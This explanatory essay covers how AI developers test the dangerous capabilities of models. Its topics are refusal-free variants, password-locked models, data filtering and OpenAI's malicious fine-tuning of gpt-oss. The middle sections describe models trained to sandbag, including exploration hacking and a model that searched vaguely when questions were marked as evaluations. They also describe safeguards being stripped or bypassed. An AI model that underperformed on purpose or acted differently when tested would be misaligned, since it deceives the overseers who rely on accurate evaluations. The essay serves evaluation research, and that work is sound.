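These results don't show how faithful OpenAI's railfree versions are. The five existing models differed widely from one another, and their makers have not published how they trained them. The study also measured behavior more than skill. The best evidence on skill is still from Bowen and colleagues, who retrained five Llama models and found that their multiple-choice accuracy changed by two points or less. Removing refusals therefore seems to leave knowledge largely intact, but it may impair judgment and candor.

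### When the variant is too weak, or too strong

Judgment and candor matter a lot in tests where people work with the model for hours. In such tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to plan chemical and biological attacks with the model's help, to see whether it could replace the few specialists who can develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic decided that it could not, partly because the model was poorly calibrated on technical matters and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Reviewers saw dose figures that turned out to be guesses, errors of a factor of ten or more, and optimistic plans that the model revised as soon as someone challenged them.

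Participants in these exercises generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, not the final model. Anthropic acknowledges that the flaws "may be more pronounced" in that version. A model that has learned to go along with every request might well go along with a bad plan too. If so, part of the evidence that Mythos 5.1 falls below the threshold came from how Anthropic prepared the model for the test. Anthropic replies that it saw some of the same flaws in the ordinary model and ran its automated tests for this threshold on the final version. It also gave Mythos 5.1 the stricter biology safeguards anyway, so less depended on the conclusion than usual.

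A reader of the same system card could easily miss the difference. Anthropic writes in its summary of findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, but explains in the detailed section a few pages later that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only one, because the normal model was prone to refuse. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this does not significantly affect its conclusions, and calls the earlier snapshot representative.

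An early snapshot may also contain less knowledge than the finished model, because training continued after the developer saved it. All of these errors make the model look less dangerous than it is, so they weaken a claim that it is below a threshold much more than a claim that it is above one.

A variant can also make the released model look more capable than it is. If the developer removes refusals by training on full answers to dangerous questions, the variant may pick up facts that the released model lacks, which would raise its score slightly. Someone who tricks the released model into answering may also get a shorter or more guarded answer than the variant would give, even when both models have the same knowledge. These errors are on the safe side for a company that wants to be sure its model stays below a danger threshold, but they become a problem when someone quotes the variant's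 score as a description of the released product.

### What the score can be used for

Testing a safeguard-free variant shows what can happen if the safeguards fail. They may fail because a user talks the model out of refusing, a customer trains the refusals away through a fine-tuning API, or someone steals the weights. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers need to test both this variant and the finished product, since the results support different decisions. A model that has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably may be fit to sell through a monitored service but unfit to release for download.

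Measuring what an ordinary user can obtain requires a separate test with safeguards on, because a score without them doesn't show how often they fail. AISI warns that its own hacking results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public use. SecureBio's biology test, BioTIER, mixes high-risk requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that it should answer. SecureBio ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards in place, after the model's limited release. The model answered 99% of the harmless requests and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. A user could get past the safeguards about a third of the time just by asking.

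Nor does a railfree version show what the model could do after training on the task itself. The points that a capable adversary might add to a developer's score, *g*, come from at least three places:

*g* = (points hidden by refusals) + (points from better prompts and tools) + (points from task-specific fine-tuning)

A good safeguard-free variant brings the first term close to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. The invented model scored 40% on a test where 60% would signal danger. If its safeguard-free version scores 52%, refusals were lowering the score by 12 points, and the margin left for everything else shrinks from 20 points to eight.

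That remaining margin matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights. Bowen and colleagues gave an example using their chemistry results, supposing that 60% on the multiple-choice test was unacceptably high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored below that and refused most dangerous requests, so the researchers suggested that these two models might be safe even with open weights, though they noted that such scores are only lower bounds. But nobody had trained either model on chemistry before the test, and anyone who downloaded the weights could do so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 55%, so it would have needed only five more points to reach the limit.

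## When fine-tuning raises a score, was the ability already there?

If someone trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on chemistry and its score rose from 55% to 65%, it would exceed Bowen and colleagues' hypothetical 60% limit. The model may already have had the ability, in which case the first test failed to bring it out and the 55% score was too low. Or the training may have added the ability, in which case 55% was accurate for the model before training.

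### Revealing and teaching

Fine-tuning reveals an ability if the model could already do the task and training only makes it do so reliably, and teaches one if the training material supplies something the model lacked.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would get the model to give such answers. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, so it may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Fine-tuning can either draw out an ability or supply it. A handful of examples may only show the model what kind of answer the trainer wants, while a large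 collection of new facts supplies the ability, as the dictionary would.

The type of training doesn't settle whether fine-tuning added an ability or drew out one the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough worked examples can teach a model behavior it would never have produced on its own, whereas training by reward may only amplify what it could already do. The paper distinguishes between making accessible behaviors more likely and expanding the set of behaviors the model can reach.

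"Accessible" is meaningless without some limit on the number of attempts. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question will pick the right letter at least once in 20 tries more than 99% of the time, so an occasional right answer to such a question is no evidence of knowledge. Working attack software written once in a hundred attempts is much better evidence, because blind luck almost never produces it.

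The distinction matters in deciding whether to blame the developer. If the ability was already there, a better prompt, more attempts or a small training run would have exposed it, and the developer had months with the model to try them. If the model learned the ability from an outsider's data, the developer could have matched the score only by obtaining similar data. A virology laboratory with ten years of unpublished notes on failed experiments could probably raise the score of almost any model, and it would be odd to fault every developer for not anticipating that. The excuse is weaker if the outsider used public data, since the developer could have used it too.

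One reply is that if a fine-tuned model gives correct instructions to someone planning an attack, the danger is the same wherever the ability came from. Greenblatt and colleagues concede part of this. Their definition of possessing a capability covers what people could extract through an ordinary paid interface, but not what users with the weights or a fine-tuning service could easily add.

The reply is right about the decision to release a model, because a rule-out claim has to hold for any ability a capable adversary could reveal or teach. But the reply doesn't show that the developer tested carelessly. The release decision also depends on whether the outsider's data would have made any freely available model just as dangerous. If so, holding back this one would protect very few people.

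### How to tell them apart

Testers can rarely observe directly what a model knew before someone trained it, so they have to infer it from how the training went.

A good first check is the number of training examples. If ten worked solutions raise a model's accuracy on hundreds of different programming problems, the model must have known most of the programming already, because ten solutions don't contain that much. Improvement after thousands of examples is weaker evidence that the ability was already there, but it doesn't show that the ability was missing, since a model may need a lot of training just to lose a persistent habit. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions of teaching and elicitation that might eventually replace such rules of thumb.

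Testers can also check whether the gain carries over to topics missing from the training data. If training on questions about bacteria raises the score on viruses, the model probably knew about viruses already. It may instead have picked up a general skill, such as using a search tool properly, so the questions on untrained topics should require specific knowledge. If the score rises only on topics in the training data, the gain probably came from that data. If the test questions themselves were in the training data, the new score may reflect only memorization.

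A third clue is how much computing power the fine-tuning used compared with the original training. A run that used a millionth as much is unlikely to have built a broad skill like programming from nothing. But a model with a good general grounding may learn narrow knowledge with very little computing power.

The most informative check is to give the same data to a weaker model. Take the invented model that scored 40% before an outsider trained it and 60% afterwards, and suppose the outsider also trained a weaker control model in exactly the same way:

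| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Weaker control | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

Fine-tuning on the same data raised the weaker model's score by 15 points, so at most 5 of the 20 points the tested model gained are specific to it. Even those 5 may not reflect a hidden ability, because a stronger model may learn more from the same material.

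This calculation assumes that a point is as easy to gain at 25% as at 40%, which may not be true. A very weak control can also mislead, because if it couldn't follow the examples at all and gained nothing, the whole 20 points would look specific to the tested model. The ideal control is very similar to the tested model but known to lack the ability.

The control shows that an outsider could have gained the other 15 points without the tested model. It doesn't prove that the models learned the ability behind those points from the training data. Both models might have been misreading the answer format, for instance, and the training might have fixed that.

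An attacker choosing between the two models would compare their final scores instead. The tested model finishes 20 points ahead, at 60% against 40%, and it was already 15 points ahead before fine-tuning. A small model-specific gain therefore weakens the claim that the developer overlooked something, but it doesn't mean the model is safe to release.

### Models with a known hidden ability

To test how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. They create such a model by training it to hide an ability it has.

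Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these locked models without using the password and measured how much of the original performance came back. Most of the work used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, criticizing faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

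On tasks that require long written answers, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 examples was not much better than training on four. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution does. With good examples, the locked models came close to the scores they got with the password on every task except the critiques.

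Training on one branch of mathematics also restored the models' performance in the others. Training on code could help unlock mathematics, even when the researchers had used a different password for each. But training on a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed well below their real ability, no matter how many examples they saw. The researchers thought this weakened Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with answers from an earlier Claude. They also trained the locked models on answers from the model they had been trained to imitate when locked, and scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than what the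 locked models were already producing, so the rise is strong evidence that fine-tuning revealed ability the models already had.

A tester who has no good examples but can recognize a correct answer can instead reward the model for correct attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried this on the locked models, and it recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and critiques. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked models' visible answers were so poor that there was little to reward.

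All of this may make fine-tuning look more powerful than it is. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found, in small controlled models, that fine-tuning changes existing abilities only minimally and that further training can revive an ability that seems lost. A password lock added by fine-tuning might therefore be shallow and easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models that had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which was still not much.

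*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a later comparison of methods on password-locked models, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025). The comparison covered prompts containing examples, training against refusals and fine-tuning on worked answers. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

Some researchers now regard password locks as too easy a test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that both prompting and further training open them readily, so a method's success may reflect a weak lock rather than a strong method. The paper also warns that if hiding an ability damages it, a method may seem weak only because the ability it failed to recover no longer exists.

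### When a model resists training by reward

Unlike training on worked examples, training by reward fails if the model never produces a good answer. In the version Jang and colleagues used, the model also learns nothing about the task from a question unless some of its answers score better than others. A model could therefore hide an ability throughout training by never giving a good answer. The researchers call this exploration hacking, because such training depends on the model exploring different answers.

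To test whether a model could keep underperforming, researchers trained Qwen3-14B to underperform in various ways and then rewarded it for doing well.

Telling the model in its prompt to underperform didn't work for long. On KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, the prompted model performed normally again within 100 training steps. A version the researchers had trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps.

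The way a model underperformed also mattered. On the biology questions in WMDP, one version tried to choose any wrong answer. It did so about 95% of the time, but rewards still raised its accuracy from 25%, the level of chance, to over 50%. Another version tried to always choose the shortest answer, and its accuracy stayed flat even though it followed this rule only about 80% of the time. Jang and colleagues explain that a fixed rule makes the model repeat the same answer, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from. On coding tasks with several checks per problem, resisting the training is harder because different attempts pass different checks.

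The researchers also trained models to underperform only under certain conditions, so they could confirm that the ability was still there. One model passed about 65% of the checks on ordinary coding tasks, but only about 20% when the code loaded a software package that AISI created for safety evaluations. A version trained only lightly to underperform reached two to three times its initial score when given rewards, but a more heavily trained version did not.

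In a simulation of the tests that OpenAI ran on its open-weight gpt-oss, another model answered biology questions using a search tool. When a question was tagged as part of an evaluation, the model searched for something vague, such as "biology studies", instead of the name of the virus. During training, it learned to search more often. Its accuracy rose on untagged questions but fell on tagged ones, even though the researchers were rewarding correct answers.

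Training on worked examples quickly removed the same locks. For the biology model, the researchers prepared 2,560 examples of proper tool use. After ten training steps, accuracy on tagged questions had risen from 80% to 98%, matching an ordinary model trained by reward. The gain carried over to the Virology Capabilities Test, where the model returned to its normal level within 60 steps. The heavily locked coding model took about 100 steps to recover its normal performance.

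The coding examples came from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which seems to conflict with the poor results that Greenblatt and colleagues got from Llama 7B's answers. One difference is that Jang and colleagues kept only the smaller model's high-scoring work. A tester may not need a teacher as strong as the model under test, as long as someone can pick out the good answers. But there may be no good answers to pick for a dangerous task that nobody has yet done well.

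Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the locked coding model's weights. Performance on ordinary tasks fell steadily as the noise increased, but moderate noise temporarily raised the score on tasks where the model was underperforming. Random noise contains no knowledge of programming, so the extra points must have come from an ability that was already there. Noise is therefore a cleaner test of this than fine-tuning, although it recovers less of the ability.

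These experiments show that a model can resist training by reward, but not that today's leading models do. The researchers deliberately trained one series of models to resist and tried only one reward method, so a stronger method might overcome the resistance. Leading models that were told only that they were in training rarely reasoned about protecting themselves from it, but Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 points when it was given much more prompting, including a ready-made strategy for underperforming. A flat score during training by reward therefore doesn't establish that a model lacks an ability. Training on worked examples is the better test where they exist, and sandbagging is one reason to require it before release.

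### Relearning what a filter removed

A locked model has an ability that it doesn't show. A model whose developer filtered dangerous material out of its pretraining data may never have had the ability, so fine-tuning would have to teach it. Many developers of open-weight biology models rely on this kind of filtering, and some use it to justify publishing the weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

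In October 2026, AISI researchers and academic colleagues published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026), a test of how well such filtering lasts. The models they studied learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting hidden parts of a sequence. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection of proteins and others on filtered versions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries.

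The unfiltered model is close to an ideal control because it has the same design, size and amount of training as the filtered one. Any difference in performance therefore comes mainly from the data that was filtered out.

Filtering worked, particularly in the larger models. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. The researchers scored the predictions by how closely they matched the ranking from laboratory measurements, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed its score on other proteins. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the viral score by 0.196 without filtering, but only 0.071 with it.

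Filtering did most of its damage on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models were also at their best. The mutation score for the influenza family fell by only 0.018, since a filter can't remove much ability where the model would have had little without it.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their training data. After this, the models predicted hidden parts of viral sequences as well as their unfiltered twins at every size. For the largest model, the fine-tuning took 12–20 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, and cost $47–79. Restoring the mutation predictions took less than half as much computing, or roughly $16–24 at the same hourly price.

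Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model a new ability with very little data when the model already has a broad grounding in the subject. The filtered models had not been trained on the viral proteins before fine-tuning, so they had to learn about them. They needed at most 1.4 billion tokens, the small units into which software divides the sequences, which is less than half a percent of the about 315 billion used in the original training. That small amount alone would suggest that fine-tuning had revealed an existing ability. But when the researchers removed only some virus families from the data, performance suffered mostly on those families, which suggests that the models needed data on a family to become good at it.

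Even so, some of the lost performance did not depend on viral data. In another experiment, the researchers trained the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average score for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Without this comparison, someone might have concluded that the filter had hardly mattered.

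Earlier work on Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, lacked that comparison. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that the developers had excluded from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without this filtering, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that 50 training steps, which took under an hour on one H100, were enough to restore filtered ability in Evo 2. They also found traces of that ability before any fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning may have partly revealed what the model could already do.

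Filtering seems to hold up better in models that work with ordinary text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on data without texts on risky biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Stephen Casper of AISI, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

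That statement was too strong. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset is available. Filtering is much harder to undo than refusal training, but refusal training is a very weak safeguard that a few hundred training steps can reverse. An attacker's main obstacle is probably finding the right data. Most protein data is public, but data on practical laboratory know-how may not be.

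Filtering may be harder to undo in larger models. The cost of restoring sequence prediction rose from about $1 at 150 million parameters to about $14 at 650 million and $47–79 at 3 billion. The researchers think this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and none had more than 3 billion parameters. Their tests also measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, not whether someone could use it to cause harm.

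### A filtered model with open weights

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training before the open release. Moonshot also tested a version without those cuts, which gives a comparison much like the protein researchers' unfiltered twins. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

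| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points. But the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor, so most of the improvement in hacking came from other training. Some of it probably came from training on ordinary programming, which requires many of the same skills as finding and exploiting a flaw.

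The 81% applies to the model that people download, and may not hold after fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hacking data can try to restore what Moonshot left out. The 90.5% is a reasonable first guess at the resulting score, but it could be higher if an outsider has more or better data than Moonshot removed.

Recovering those points may well be easier than in the protein models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. If the company made its cuts only in this added training, whatever K3 had already learned about attacks is still in the weights, and part of the gain from fine-tuning would come from revealing it.

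An attacker might not bother to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin notes that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solves 85.7% of the same tasks with no extra training. If an outsider does train Kimi K3.1 Pro and it scores 90%, that will be weak evidence against Moonshot's testing, because the company had already measured and published what the model could do with the missing material.

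## How did OpenAI test a maliciously fine-tuned version of its open model?

Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro don't show how much capability an attacker could add by training the published model. OpenAI tried to measure this for one of its own models in August 2025. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model with about 117 billion parameters, OpenAI researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Their study is the most detailed public example of a developer doing this to its own model. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions.

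Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates reveal little about what someone could do with the model after retraining it. OpenAI's safety framework included fine-tuning tests before an open release.

### What each stage of training added

The researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They first used reinforcement learning to cut its refusal rate to almost 0%, without harming its general science scores. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on biology questions while it had access to a web browser. They trained a separate version for hacking.

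OpenAI used four of its own tests to measure how the fine-tuning affected the model's biology capabilities. One has multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up from colleagues or in the laboratory. Another requires long answers about the five stages of making a biological weapon. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. TroubleshootingBench, a new test, has 52 similar questions based on protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

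*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with its refusals | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
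| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 (open) | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (open) | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, and the 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42%.

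Because the researchers tested each stage, it is possible to split the gain into the three parts of *g*, the points that an adversary might add:

| Test | Removing refusals | Adding browsing | Biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | −1.0 | +8.4 | +0.3 |
| Long answers | +62.5 | +4.4 | +4.6 |
| ProtocolQA | −4.0 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

Removing refusals greatly raised scores on the long answers, where the original model scored zero because it refused, but hardly changed them elsewhere. Browsing produced almost all of the gain in tacit knowledge. Since the model could look things up, that gain is little evidence of knowledge stored in the weights. Task-specific fine-tuning, which only a fairly skilled outsider could reproduce, never added more than five points.

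Some of these differences are too small to interpret. On ProtocolQA, the four points the model lost with its refusals equal about four questions, and the biology training gained it about three questions. The entire improvement on TroubleshootingBench equals less than one and a half questions.

Wallace and colleagues did not expect a dramatic change, because gpt-oss had already gone through a lot of reward training. A model with less prior training might have gained more.

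SecureBio also ran four knowledge tests of its own. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks and had experts probe it. Overall, it rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

### Hacking

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest problems in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

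The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

The two changes that had helped in biology didn't help with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

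Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on worked solutions from a precursor of o3, and tried software that picked the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder in a live network would probably get caught.

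The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. The researchers think this explains why training on hacking achieved so little. That is plausible, but the failures also suggest that their result is some way below the model's limit, because better software around a model, called a scaffold, can reduce them. The researchers acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds, and that scaffolds that tracked progress and divided the work among several agents had improved performance in other studies.

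### Did the model stay below "High"?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking, even after this training. Much of the argument relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored lower than o3, so it should be below High too.

The gap was clear on the two protocol tests, at 11.0 and 6.5 points, but was about a point or less on the other two. Wallace and colleagues write that their model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but their chart shows o3 a point ahead, and OpenAI lists o3 as the best performer.

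A weakness of the comparison is that o3 was itself close to the threshold, so scoring a little below o3 leaves only a small margin. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's method, points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, all except ProtocolQA. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

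The biology conclusion depends heavily on protocol troubleshooting. The fine-tuned model scored more than three times the experts' estimated 20% on the long answers. On virology questions from SecureBio, every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%. OpenAI explained the rating by saying that gpt-oss fell short on complex protocol debugging and could not process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

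Whether ProtocolQA deserves so much weight is debatable. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research institute Epoch AI judged SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA. In OpenAI's favor, the company used the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, and its model also fell well short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols the model couldn't have seen in training.

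### Would a better attempt have succeeded?

The fine-tuned model scored 25.8 points below experts on ProtocolQA and 10.7 points below them on TroubleshootingBench. Each gap was about ten times the gain from biology training on that benchmark, so slightly better training would not have closed it. These gaps are better evidence than the comparison with o3, though this assumes that the expert scores are close to the level OpenAI considers dangerous.

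Wallace and colleagues also assumed a quite capable attacker, with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At roughly $4 an hour, the rate implied by Maiwald and colleagues' costs for the protein models, that would cost about $8 million. An attacker with $1 million could afford about an eighth of the computing used in the original training.

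But money doesn't guarantee good data, and the researchers describe their datasets as relatively small and incomplete. The hacking set, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and they list this as a possible source of further gains.

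OpenAI has indirect evidence that more biology data might not help much. It had roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training and made no such cut for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests once their refusals were gone. But halving general biology data is a much milder step than removing the most hazardous texts, so the comparison doesn't show what restoring those texts would do.

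Eric Wallace, OpenAI's lead researcher on the study, called its goal a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming*. But the OpenAI model card describes the hacking results as likely "lower bounds" on the model's ability. An upper bound is reasonable for a novice working alone, who could not come close to matching OpenAI's effort, but a well-equipped group with better data or a better scaffold could exceed OpenAI's results.

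With open weights, however, a novice doesn't have to do the training, because somebody else can do it, perhaps for an innocent purpose, and publish the result. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and releases the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded that case, so METR did not assess it. The study also can't show what people will be able to do in later years, when they have stronger models to generate training examples and better training methods.

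### Did the release add much to existing open models?

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already download. It found that on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model, without any special training, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

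The scores support this for the long answers, where DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Thinking did better than gpt-oss, and for tacit knowledge, where Kimi K2 was about a point behind. They support it less well for protocol troubleshooting, where the fine-tuned model led the best open competitor by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench. The lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant, as was the original gpt-oss model's lead. So gpt-oss improved on earlier open models most in protocol troubleshooting, the skill OpenAI relied on to rate it below High.

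The comparison was biased against gpt-oss, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models or give them a browser in the main tests, though they used special prompts to get past refusals on the long answers, as the online edition of the OpenAI model card explains. The gaps would probably have been smaller if the other models had received the same treatment. As a rough check on browsing, the researchers also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

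The result also depended on timing, because gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance over other open models a few weeks earlier. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI then cited their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

This shows a general problem with judging a release by what it adds. If each new open model scores four points above the previous best, every developer can call its own contribution small, but five releases raise the best score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognize this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of small steps could take open models to High or Critical.

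### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on the method. METR, which published its own account in October 2025, had seen an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI had tried the method on that model before applying the reviewers' advice to gpt-oss. The reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

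OpenAI asked METR only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, either for bringing out dangerous abilities or for adding tests. METR did not assess the model as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper at OpenAI's request.

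METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the one biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI corrected a version of that test that had overstated scores and reran all the models. It also added training on finding errors in protocols, showed how scores changed with more computing time, described the attacker it had in mind, and separated refusals from real failures. According to METR's table, OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the urgent ones. METR says OpenAI counted nine.

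These changes made the result more credible. If the researchers had neglected protocol errors in training, a low ProtocolQA score would have been weak evidence that the model lacked the skill, and the version of the test that inflated scores would have made the model look closer to the experts than it was.

OpenAI also turned down a proposal, which the reviewers considered urgent, to estimate what someone could do by using a stronger closed model for the requests it would answer and an open model for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the exercise would reveal little. That is true of those tests, but one of the more practical ways an open model could add to the danger remains unmeasured.

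The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. OpenAI's model card lists the criteria as clarified, but METR considers the request only partly met.

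Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI trained the model and how it scored, but not how OpenAI concluded from those scores that the model was "below High". The model card gives only one explicit figure for this step, an indicative threshold of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. METR would prefer that developers publish their thresholds and keep them fixed across models, or at least show any updates to outside reviewers before running the tests.

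### The comparison in late 2026

The open models that OpenAI used for comparison are now well out of date. Kimi K2 was one of the strongest in August 2025, but Moonshot has since released K3 and the much stronger K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's and Moonshot's hacking scores come from different tests and can't be compared directly. Still, an attacker today would have little reason to start from a model that could not get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without help.

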